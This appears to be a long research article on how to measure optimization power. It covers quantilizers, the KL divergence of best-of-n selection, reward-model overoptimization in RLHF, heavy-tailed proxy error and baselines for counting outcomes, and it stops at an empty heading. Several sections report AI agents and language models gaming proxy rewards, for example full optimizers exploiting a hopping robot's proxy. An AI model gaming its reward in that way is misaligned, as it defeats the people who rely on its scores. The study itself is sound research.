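Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that costs are never negative. If the utility function also omits benefits, a baseline can be harmless on average even though some of its actions cause large losses. For example, if half of its actions have an unlisted benefit of 100 and the other half an unlisted cost of 100, the average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might choose only from the costly half. If unlisted benefits can't exceed c, a guarantee still holds with an extra loss of c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c at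 q = 0.1. If unlisted benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee fails. In that case, if unlisted costs are also unlimited, only imitating the baseline guarantees anything, while if they are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization.

Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, with 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task as the baseline. In one, the agent controlled a hopping robot and earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while the true score counted distance and time. Full optimizers gamed the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than quantilizers. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

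MIRI acknowledged that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the baseline, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The second problem shows up when the bits used in each round are added together. Suppose the baseline is a trader who sells on one day in ten, independently of other days. The baseline probability of selling ten days in a row is then one in 10 billion. An agent that quantilizes separately each day with q = 0.1, and ranks selling first, sells every day. It uses 3.3 bits a day, which adds up to 33 bits over ten days.

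### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Best-of-n selection is easier to run because it needs only samples and a score. Language-model developers use it to pick a response and usually report its strength as the KL divergence from the model that produced the samples.

Assume continuous outcomes again, and let v be the fraction of the baseline that is worse than the chosen draw. Selection multiplies the baseline density at v by n · v^(n−1), the expression that served earlier as a likelihood for inferring n. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outcomes:

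KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln v)

For the best of n draws, ln v averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats. For n = 1,024 that is 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 multiplies every density in its top fraction by 1,024, so its KL divergence is exactly 10 bits.

| Policy | KL divergence (bits) | Average optimization power (bits) | Largest factor on any probability |
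|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the top 1/1,024 | 10 | 11.44 | 1,024 |
| Best of 1,024 draws | 8.56 | 10.83 | 1,024 |
| Smooth weighting toward better outcomes | 6.48 | 10.83 | no limit |

The first two policies both involve "one in 1,024", but best-of-1,024 misses the top 1/1,024 of the baseline about 37 percent of the time. Subtracting the 1.44 bits that an idle process scores makes the quantilizer's optimization power equal its KL divergence, at 10 bits, but leaves best-of-1,024 with an optimization power of 9.39 bits and a KL divergence of 8.56.

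The policy in the last row weights each outcome by 1 over its tail probability, raised to a power of about 0.87. It has the smallest KL divergence of any policy with the same average optimization power as best-of-1,024. Best-of-n never makes an outcome more than n times as likely as the baseline does, so it shares the quantilizer's limit on cost, with n in place of 1/q. The policy in the last row has no such limit, because it can multiply the probability of a very rare outcome by any amount.

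A low KL divergence therefore does not limit the risk of disaster as tightly as the quantilizer's bound does. Suppose the baseline causes a disaster once in a million actions, and a policy does so once in a hundred but otherwise copies the baseline. The policy's KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.12 bits. A quantilizer at 0.12 bits could raise the rate of disasters by at most 9 percent, while this policy raises it 10,000-fold.

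The formula for best-of-n also has a condition that much of the literature left out. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula gives an upper bound on the true KL divergence. In its simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output almost every time, and the KL divergence can't exceed 1 bit. But the formula's value keeps growing, reaching 8.56 bits at n = 1,024.

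The level tray behaves the same way. At n = 8, the true value is 1.68 bits and the formula gives 1.74. At n = 64, the true value has almost reached its ceiling of 3 bits, but the formula gives 4.58.

The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no single output has a probability above δ. Long free-form answers might each have a probability below one in a billion, which makes this bound about 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. For short answers, the formula can be too high. If the highest-scoring reply has a probability of 1/100, best-of-1,000 almost always finds it, and the true KL divergence is about 6.6 bits instead of the 8.5 that the formula gives. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the starting model's own probability for the selected reply.

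### Reward-model overoptimization

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and serves as a proxy for human judgment. Further training then pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to keep training within the range where the proxy is accurate.

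Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as that divergence grows. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, with 10 percent reserved for validation, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimized GPT-3-type language models against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

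The gold score rose at first and then, for many proxies, fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. In the first curve, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at its peak. In the second, it does so at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its prediction held up well when they tested it at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

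Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model hardly learned anything. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart, in which responses drift away from those the reward model learned from. With independent normal noise, the gold score should rise in fixed proportion to the proxy score, as in the earlier example of halved scores, so regressional Goodhart can lower the slope but can't turn the curve downward. The experiment doesn't isolate either mechanism, so the attribution is an interpretation of a curve that fits the data.

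Reinforcement learning reached a given gold score at a much higher KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did, and its gold score also began to fall at a much higher divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes, such as different wording, can raise the divergence without affecting quality or either score, while a small, well-aimed change may matter a great deal.

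Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within a single method but should not be used to compare optimization between methods. Manheim had anticipated this in his reply to Steiner. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the scores and later reached a higher gold peak.

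In their main setup, a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not change the gold score at that divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

### Heavy-tailed error

A proxy's error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. This can determine whether a given number of bits of optimization helps.

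Suppose half of all answers are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. The proxy adds an independent error to that value, and we accept only answers above a threshold. Suppose also that the error is either standard normal, which is light-tailed, or follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for x of 1 or more. The share of good answers among those accepted is then:

| Bits of selection | Normal error | Power-law error |
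|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 78% |
| 5 | 92% | 59% |
| 10 | 97% | 52% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 50.05% |

Under the power law, an error of 1,000 is almost as likely as one of 999, so a good answer is barely more likely than a bad one to pass a high threshold. Selection improves the answers for about the first bit of optimization, and further selection gradually reverses the improvement.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind and extend them to the KL penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, and no more real value than that model. Under the power law, for example, the error averages 2. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 5 percent increases the average to about 102, at a KL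 divergence of 0.71 bits. Raising the chance of an error above 1 million to 0.005 percent gives the same average at a KL divergence of 0.0012 bits. The total divergence falls because the policy needs to produce more extreme errors less often, and their frequency shrinks faster than the divergence per error grows.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of real value, and real value is light-tailed with no upper bound, then relaxing the penalty on the optimal policy makes real value grow without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the result depends on the error's tail. Normal error gives only a very weak form of the law, while power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal's gives a strong form, in which proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

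To test which kind of error actual reward models have, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one on random tokens was ambiguous. Because 30,000 samples reach only about 15 bits into the tail and can't show how it behaves beyond that, they also searched for high-scoring sequences directly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

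The light tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, since light-tailed error that is independent of quality should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, so that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selecting on a proxy fails because its error depends on quality, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for middling answers, between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. A proxy score of 6 then requires either an answer of quality 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or a middling answer with an error of around three standard deviations, which has a probability of about one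 in a thousand. Harsh selection therefore ends up accepting middling answers. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average quality as 0, but it should be 1, because an answer at the top of the middling range needs the smallest error. Quality stops improving in either case. The assumption that error is independent of quality is too strong for practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalization that doesn't need it.

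### What a known starting model settles

Language models remove one difficulty that stopped Altair in 2012, which was having to imagine the world without the optimizer. The starting model provides that baseline, and developers can run it. It assigns a probability to every possible response, so anyone who has it can draw samples and compute a trained successor's KL divergence from it.

The measured KL divergence also depends on the choice of starting model and prompts. Gao and colleagues measured from GPT-3 models that had already been trained on human demonstrations. Measuring from the raw models would have included the effect of those demonstrations. A reported KL divergence is usually an average over a collection of prompts, and a model may have changed far more on medical questions than on poems.

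The baseline is also a distribution over responses, while the goal usually concerns their effects. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely replies to a question, half of them correct. A policy that chooses at random among the correct replies has a KL divergence of 1 bit from the model. A policy that gives one particular correct reply half the time and one particular wrong reply the other half has a divergence of 9 bits, though it is no more accurate than the model. If we group the replies into correct and wrong before comparing distributions, the divergences become 1 bit and 0. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed comparing how often a policy visits each state instead of how it chooses actions. Kwa and colleagues cite this proposal but note that a KL penalty fails there too when tails are heavy.

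Zero on this scale means no optimization beyond the starting model, which has itself been heavily trained. Suppose a model writes 100-token replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with an entropy of 3 bits per token. Its KL divergence from a baseline in which every 100-token string is equally likely is about 1,260 bits, before anyone selects among its replies. The 8.56 bits of best-of-1,024 are less than 1% of that.

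## Does counting all outcomes equally give a neutral baseline?

When nobody can say what would have happened without the optimizer, the simplest baseline gives every possible outcome the same probability. Yudkowsky's method allows this when the list of outcomes is finite. The score still depends on which outcomes someone chooses to list, even though equal probabilities seem to require no opinion about the world.

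### Lengthening the list

Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, and it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, 0 is the single best of 10^10 possible outcomes, so the program scores 33.2 bits. If the printer can handle twenty digits, the same output scores 66.4 bits. The example comes from a 2012 LessWrong post, which credits the point to Tim Tyler, who thought the measure mostly reflected the size of the space of candidate solutions.

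Tyler's own version asked for the smallest prime above one million, with an upper limit of either a billion or a trillion. The answer is 1,000,003 in both cases, and the higher limit makes it no harder to find. The score depends on the limit, and also on whether the list includes numbers that aren't prime:

| Numbers on the list | Bits, up to a billion | Bits, up to a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All whole numbers above one million | 29.9 | 39.9 |
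| Only the primes among them | 25.6 | 35.1 |

Counting can still measure by how many bits one optimizer beat another on the same problem, because new outcomes at the bottom of a ranking add the same number of bits to every outcome above them. On the ten-digit printer, a program that prints 99 scores 26.6 bits, which is 6.6 fewer than one that prints 0. On the twenty-digit printer, the gap is still 6.6 bits. To compare scores on different problems, we need a reason for where each list of outcomes ends.

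Many lists of outcomes have no natural end. Tyler mentioned searches for the shortest program that does a given job, such as reproducing the human genome. If the list contains every program up to one gigabyte, the best program scores about 8 billion bits. With a limit of ten gigabytes it scores about 80 billion, though Tyler doubted that the extra candidates would make the problem any harder. Without a limit, the outcomes can't all be equally probable, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Letting the limit grow doesn't solve the problem either. If a program's output is a number and smaller numbers rank higher, the score for printing 0 rises without bound as the limit grows, while if larger numbers rank higher, the score for printing a million shrinks toward zero.

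A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same point with a list of outcomes that includes the laws of physics holding and "a zillion ways to break the laws of physics". Anything that prefers the laws to hold would then count as a superb optimizer. If we add 1,016 impossible resting places in mid-air to the level tray's eight slots, and rank them all below the slots, the list grows to 1,024 outcomes and every slot scores 7 more bits. A ball that nobody steers would then average 8.09 bits instead of 1.09.

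A counterfactual baseline removes this problem because it assigns the impossible places probability zero. The commenter favored such a baseline, but thought a uniform one was fine where we know the outcomes are equally possible. The commenter also thought that anyone who tries to do without a baseline ends up using one anyway while pretending it is objective.

### Splitting and merging options

Counting actions instead of outcomes has a similar problem. *A universal score for optimizers* (levin, 2018) applies Yudkowsky's formula to the actions available to an agent, counting each one equally. This amounts to a contest between the agent and a bot that acts at random and wins ties. levin hoped for a universal score that could show, for example, that AlphaZero is better at Go than IBM's Deep Blue was at chess.

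Alex Mennen objected in the comments that merging several very similar actions into one changes the score. Suppose a commuter can go to work by train, by bus, by bicycle or on foot, in that order of preference, and takes the bus. Two of the four options are at least as good as the bus, so the score is 1 bit. If we count each of the train's twelve carriages as a separate option, 13 of 15 options are at least as good, and the same choice scores only 0.21 bits. If we instead count one train but twelve walking routes, only 2 of 15 are at least as good, and the same choice scores 2.91 bits.

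levin agreed and had no solid solution. Merging all options that lead to equally good results may look like a principled rule, but it goes too far. A lottery with a million tickets and one prize would have only two outcomes, winning and losing, and winning would be worth 1 bit instead of 20. The rarity of a win is exactly what the measure should record.

In the comments on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, one participant suggested listing every signal the optimizer could send, which at least has a physical definition. An AI with a one-gigabit network connection can send 2^(10^9) different signals in a second, and the baseline would treat them as equally likely. This separates skill from physical power. A paralyzed person whose brain works normally wouldn't score lower for being unable to raise an arm, since no signal from the brain would raise it.

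Another participant replied that this is a flat prior like any other, and that treating these particular possibilities as equally likely still needs a justification. The reply added that forest fires and natural selection have no clear output channels, and that random signals can do great damage. A car with random inputs jerks around and hits things, while a car with no abilities sits still. If 990 out of 1,000 equally likely sequences of control signals end in a crash, a parked car is credited with 6.6 bits of optimization for staying parked. The first participant answered that a car under random control is what zero intelligence looks like. The same choice of baseline arises between a robot arm that drops the ball at random and one that is switched off.

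The same participant offered several lists for natural selection. We could compare a genome with random DNA of the same length, or compare the mutations that became fixed in a population with random subsets of all the mutations that occurred. Random DNA with 3 billion base pairs gives a maximum score of 6 billion bits, at 2 bits per pair. Twenty mutations have only 2^20 subsets, so the maximum is 20 bits.

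### Repeating a choice

Another difficulty appears when an agent repeats an action. In a game levin describes, an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 each round and receives that number as its utility. The agent always picks 8, and its score depends on how many sequences of picks would have reached at least the same total.

| Rounds | Sequences at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 1.74 |
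| 2 | 15 of 100 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 84 of 1,000 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 495 of 10,000 | 4.34 |
| 10 | about 28 million of 10 billion | 8.47 |

The agent found a decent answer in the first round and has learned nothing since, but its score keeps growing. levin suspected this was an artifact of how volumes grow with the number of dimensions. As the rounds add up, the average of random picks clusters more tightly around 5.5, so a steady 8 becomes rarer. In the long run each extra round adds about 0.6 bits. The score of an agent that always picks 5 shrinks instead, from 0.74 bits after one round to 0.64 after two, and approaches zero.

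Dividing by the number of rounds doesn't fix this. It worked for the solver that finished the same puzzle perfectly ten times, because 30 bits over ten puzzles is 3 bits per puzzle. Here the score per round falls from 1.74 after one round to 1.37 after two and 0.85 after ten, because the preference is over the total.

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that giving more weight to strategies that short computer programs can produce would cap the score. She also pointed out that in an environment with chance events we should count policies instead of sequences of actions, which changes the list again. Suppose someone tosses a coin between two rounds of the game, and the result affects nothing. A policy now specifies a pick for the first round, one for the second round after heads and one for the second round after tails, so there are 1,000 policies. Of these, 95 have an expected total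 of at least 16. Adding the coin therefore raises the score of the agent that always picks 8 from 2.74 bits to 3.40.

### Easy solutions in large spaces

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related problem in 2008, in reply to Yudkowsky. He compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two consecutive bits may differ, which leaves only two valid answers, all ones and all zeros. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. The first task scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, and the second scores less because many more files qualify. If there were 2^1,000,000 pleasant files, for example, it would score 9 million bits.

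Ord thought this was backwards. A few lines of code complete the first task almost instantly, while composing a song takes far more of what we normally mean by intelligence. He also asked about a program that outputs 100 million bits encoding the solution to a large travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest route through many cities. If only two strings are valid, this program gets 99,999,999 bits, the same as a program that prints 100 million zeros.

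Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to a mind that sees the short program at once, because such a mind invents the program without apparent effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle with every bit, and might also find it very easy to sing MP3s. The first task really would be harder for someone trying random strings with a tester that reports only success or failure. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to define optimization power separately from impressiveness, and then build the notion of impressiveness on top of optimization power.

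His reply defends the arithmetic, but it also shows that the uniform baseline describes a searcher that sees no patterns, learns nothing from its failures and is as likely to try one string as any other. This baseline may be useful as a common yardstick, but it isn't neutral, because a person, a chimpanzee and a gradient-descent program would each try the strings in a different order.

### The principle of indifference

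Counting all outcomes equally follows the *principle of indifference*, also known as the principle of insufficient reason. Under this principle, we give possibilities equal probabilities when we know of no reason to favor one over another. Its weakness is that we can often list the possibilities in one situation in several ways, and the probabilities we get depend on which list we use.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example in 1889. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord is to be at least as long as the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. We could choose at random the chord's two endpoints on the circle, its distance from the center, or the position of its midpoint in the disk. Each of these methods sounds like picking a chord at random.

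Now let a machine draw chords and prefer longer ones. Its optimization power for two results is:

| What is uniform | Bits for a chord as long as the triangle's side | Bits for a chord at 99% of the diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints along the edge | 1.58 | 3.47 |
| Distance from the center | 1 | 2.83 |
| Midpoint within the disk | 2 | 5.65 |

The corresponding probabilities for the triangle's side are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Choosing the midpoint always gives twice as many bits as choosing the distance, so the disagreement grows as the machine gets better. The disagreement also remains when we compare two machines. If one machine reaches 99% of the diameter and another only the triangle's side, the gap between them is 1.83 bits when we choose the distance and 3.65 when we choose the midpoint.

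The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied in 1973 that Bertrand's question has a definite answer. The question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if someone enlarges the circle or moves it. Among these baselines, only a uniform distance from the center meets both conditions, and it gives 1/2. Jaynes also reported that he threw straws at a circle drawn on the floor and got results that matched this answer.

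The reply works for straws thrown from a height, because the thrower can't aim well enough to favor one position of the circle over another. But if we spin a pointer at the center twice and join the two points it marks on the edge, the endpoints are uniformly distributed and the answer is 1/3. The process that produces the outcomes has to have the symmetry, and the wording of the question can't guarantee that it does.

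Symmetry gives a uniform baseline if we can swap any outcome for any other without changing anything that affects their chances. Eight identical slots around a well-balanced roulette wheel meet this condition, since turning the wheel moves each slot into the place of the next. Eight slots in a straight tray don't quite meet it, because the two end slots each have a wall on one side. Flipping the tray around shows only that each slot has the same chance as the matching slot at the other end. Even if the tray is level, we would have to shake it to check the assumption that every slot has a chance of 1/8.

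In other cases, symmetry gives no usable baseline. If we know only that a length is positive, and want a distribution that stays the same when we switch from inches to meters, its density must be proportional to 1/x. The area under that curve is infinite, so we can't use it to calculate a tail probability. For the possible arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms, symmetry doesn't even suggest a candidate baseline, because no physical symmetry exchanges a working car for a heap of the same atoms.

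### Active information

A dispute about evolution turned on the same choice of baseline. William Dembski and Robert Marks are advocates of *intelligent design*, the claim that complex living things need an intelligent cause and can't have come about through natural selection alone. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, define a score for searches that resembles optimization power. Let p be the probability that blind search hits a target, and q the probability that the search under study hits it. Then

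endogenous information = −log₂ p

exogenous information = −log₂ q

active information = log₂(q / p)

Endogenous information measures how hard the target is to find by blind search, and exogenous information measures how hard it is to find by the search in question. Active information is the first minus the second. Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different tries open it with probability 8/100,000, which gives 13.6 bits of endogenous information. A hint that every digit is even leaves only 3,125 combinations, so eight tries succeed with probability 8/3,125, which gives 8.6 bits of exogenous information. The hint therefore provides 5 bits of active information. A false hint that all the digits are odd would reduce the probability of success to zero, and active information would be minus infinity.

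If p comes from counting all outcomes equally, endogenous information is the optimization power of hitting the target when all hits are equally good. A search that always succeeds has the same amount of active information. For other searches, active information and optimization power can differ, because active information is calculated from the probability of success and optimization power from the outcome the search reaches.

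Dembski and Marks assume a uniform distribution for a search with no knowledge of the problem, citing Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason. They compare active information to decibels, which always need a reference level, and say that "other baselines can be used". The measure is therefore sound as bookkeeping relative to a chosen baseline.

The choice of baseline can noticeably change the measured result. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), by a critic, uses the example of Richard Dawkins's Weasel program, which evolves a random string of characters into a line from *Hamlet*. A monkey with a typewriter would need about 10^40 tries, while one version of the program takes about 728. The active information is the logarithm of the ratio, about 124 bits. This figure assumes that the monkey hits each of 27 keys (26 letters and a space) equally often.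 According to Dembski and Marks, using the real frequencies of English letters saves 0.709 bits per character. If the letters in the 28-character line are typical of English, a baseline monkey that types at those frequencies would reduce the program's active information to about 104 bits.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The argument against evolution also relies on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström explains the basic theorem in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), a critique of Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. The theorem covers every function that assigns one of a finite set of values to each point in a finite set. An algorithm examines points one at a time, without repeats, and may use what it has seen to choose the next. Averaged over all the functions,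 every algorithm, including blind search, has the same probability of finding a good value within a given number of steps.

Averaged over all possible rankings of the outcomes, a process that has no information about the ranking scores the same optimization power as chance. Suppose a robot arm always puts the ball in the same slot of the level tray, and we average its score over all 40,320 ways to rank the eight slots. Its slot comes first in an eighth of the rankings, second in another eighth, and so on, so the average is 1.09 bits, the same as for a ball left to chance. An arm that receives the ranking and acts on it can score 3 bits every time, so the result limits only processes that have no information about what counts as good.

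Equal weighting matters as much for search. In a row of 1,024 positions whose heights rise steadily to a single peak and then fall, comparing two neighboring heights shows which side the peak is on. An algorithm can therefore keep halving the row and find the peak after looking at about 20 positions, while blind search looks at about 512 on average. If we instead weight every possible pattern of heights equally, most of them jagged noise, the advantage disappears because comparing two neighbors then reveals nothing about the rest of the row.

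Häggström points out that picking one function at random from all possible functions, with equal probability, is the same as picking the value at each point independently. For DNA, a genome's fitness would then carry no information about the fitness of a genome that differs from it by one letter. But children are born with new mutations and are usually about as healthy as their parents.

As Häggström reconstructs it, Dembski's argument starts from the odds against making a complex organism by picking DNA at random. Häggström agrees that these odds are hopeless, and puts them between 10^1,000 and 10^1,000,000,000 to 1. Dembski then uses the theorem to claim that no other algorithm can be expected to do better unless the algorithm is fitted to the fitness function or vice versa, which requires a designer. Häggström considers the theorem correct but banal, and takes it to show that an efficient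 search has to exploit some regularity in the function. The theorem doesn't show that fitness functions lack such regularities, or that only an intelligent agent could produce them.

*Häggström: Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007), a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, reports that Dembski and Marks published an attempted refutation of Häggström's argument and that Häggström replied. Häggström's central complaint, as the post's title indicates, is that a uniform distribution is a hypothesis about the world and has to be defended as one. In their 2009 paper, Dembski and Marks accept that algorithms can do much better than average on particular kinds of problem. In their view, this does not contradict the theorems, because the programmer supplies the information that makes it possible.

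Dembski and Marks (2010) then extended the argument to the choice of the search itself, proving two results in *The Search for a Search*. One, the "horizontal" theorem, is that the average relative performance of searches never exceeds that of blind search. In the tray example, suppose a search picks the first slot half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven. It has 2 bits of active information if the target is the first slot, and −0.81 bits if it is any other. The average is −0.46 bits if all eight slots are equally likely to be the target, but +0.88 bits if the first slot is the target 60 percent of the time.

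Their "vertical" theorem says that finding a good search gets exponentially harder as the required active information increases. How much harder depends on what we count as a search. Suppose a search can be any way of dividing probability among the eight slots, with all divisions equally likely. Then a random search has a 1/128 chance of hitting the target at least half the time, so finding a search with at least 2 bits of active information requires 7 bits. If we instead count only the eight searches that each always pick one particular slot, one in eight hits the target every time, so finding a search with 3 bits of active information requires 3 bits. Measuring over searches instead of outcomes therefore still requires someone to choose which possibilities to count.

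*Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) says that its authors never questioned the theorems of Dembski, Marks and their co-author Winston Ewert, only the conclusions drawn from them. In the critics' simple model, organisms reproduce and have genotypes that differ in fitness, and evolution finds higher fitness much more effectively than random guessing. The fitness surface then contains active information, but the critics ask whether a designer must have set it up.

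We can't tell from the number of bits what caused them. Any departure from a uniform distribution, whatever its cause, makes some outcomes more likely than counting suggests, and so has positive active information for those outcomes. On the tray that tilts toward the bad end, gravity alone raises the probability that the ball lands in the worst slot from 1/8 to 1/4, which is 1 bit of active information.

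## Does an optimizer stop being one once it is fully understood?

When counting outcomes gives no neutral baseline, an observer could use their own expectations instead. But then the score depends on how much the observer knows. Someone who has studied a system closely expects it to succeed, so if optimization power measures surprise, they will score the system close to zero.

In a 2023 comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that if a measure depends on how narrow a target an agent hits under some prior, then learning about the agent's inner workings should make its outputs "objectively less optimized". Programmers who write an optimization algorithm, and so know where it will end up, would have to conclude that it isn't an optimization algorithm. Baker knew of various fixes but found them all "pretty ad-hoc".

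### Surprise on the assumption of no optimizer

Alex Altair replied that Baker might be missing what Yudkowsky meant. An optimizer's success is surprising only if we assume that no optimizer is present, and the observer doesn't have to believe this. In Altair's view, learning more about the system makes the result less surprising to the observer without making the system any less of an optimizer.

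In the example of the level tray with eight slots, suppose the robot arm either steers the ball to the best slot every time or leaves it to chance, and the observer isn't sure which. The ball ends up in the best slot.

| Observer's confidence that the arm steers | Probability of the best slot, given everything the observer believes | Bits from that probability | Bits if we assume no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
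| 0% | 12.5% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.83 | 3 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.13 | 3 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.01 | 3 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 3 |

Baker's objection applies to the third column, and Altair's reading gives the fourth.

Baker objected, "But then if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. To locate an atom, one would replace parts of the world with random noise and look for the smallest part whose replacement reduces the probability of the hypothesis to zero. Baker doubted that anyone could develop an atomic theory from such a definition.

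Altair answered that optimization power measures how much optimization is happening but doesn't define it. For him, optimization is what happens when a system's state moves up an ordering. In the same way, an object's length tells us how much of it there is, but "a thing that has length" is not what "object" means. The research group Dovetail keeps the two apart in its terminology. It defines an optimizing system by an ordering of states alone, and counts bits only if the states also have a probability measure. (It reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time.)

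The distinction answers the comparison with atoms, but the comparison with length is not exact. Altair says that where there is no object, the length is zero, but a ball that nobody steers still averages 1.09 bits on the level tray. We can also measure a table without asking what the room would be like without it, whereas measuring optimization power requires answering that kind of question.

Yudkowsky's account of optimization still depends on an observer. LessWrong's page on optimization, which he last edited in May 2026, describes it as "a viewpoint we take on a process". The viewpoint is useful when we can easily predict properties of the outcome by supposing that something forced them toward a target. The page's example is a chess game against Magnus Carlsen or the program Stockfish, in which we can easily predict who will win.

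A viewpoint like this can remain useful even when the mechanism is fully understood. A programmer who could trace every line of Stockfish's code would still predict the winner faster by assuming that the program plays to win. But under the same definition, optimizers move the world into "otherwise-improbable states", and we need a baseline to identify those states.

### The map and the territory

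Writers on LessWrong often contrast the territory (the world itself) with the map (someone's beliefs about it). Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* used this contrast to restate Baker's objection, saying that length seemed to belong to the territory, while Yudkowsky's measure seemed "much more map-shaped".

Part of the complaint was that the measure depends only on the result, not on how the agent got there. Suppose someone ranks 1,024 equally likely worlds by preference and has two buttons. One produces the top-ranked world, and the other produces a taco, which gives the world ranked 512th. Pressing the first button scores 10 bits and pressing the second scores 1 bit, though both take the same movement of a finger. The commenter also hesitated to attribute a lot of optimization power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home.

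Stuart Armstrong, whose 2012 LessWrong post contains the printer example, had already accepted a similar consequence. He wrote that, by Yudkowsky's measure, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He did not see this as a drawback, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be elsewhere.

The commenter wanted a measure of how hard a goal is for a given agent to achieve in a given environment. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Getting a bottle of water is trivial if one is within reach, and vastly harder if the agent has to construct it from matter in thermal equilibrium.

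A non-uniform baseline can partly capture this. If a taco turns up without effort half the time in Berkeley and once in 1,024 times in the desert, getting one scores 1 bit in Berkeley and 10 in the desert. But it is unclear how anyone knows these probabilities. The commenter thought that choosing the right default distribution amounts to working out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to determine. The commenter still expected a correct default to exist, but thought it would depend on both map and territory.

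### Ice cubes and uncertainty

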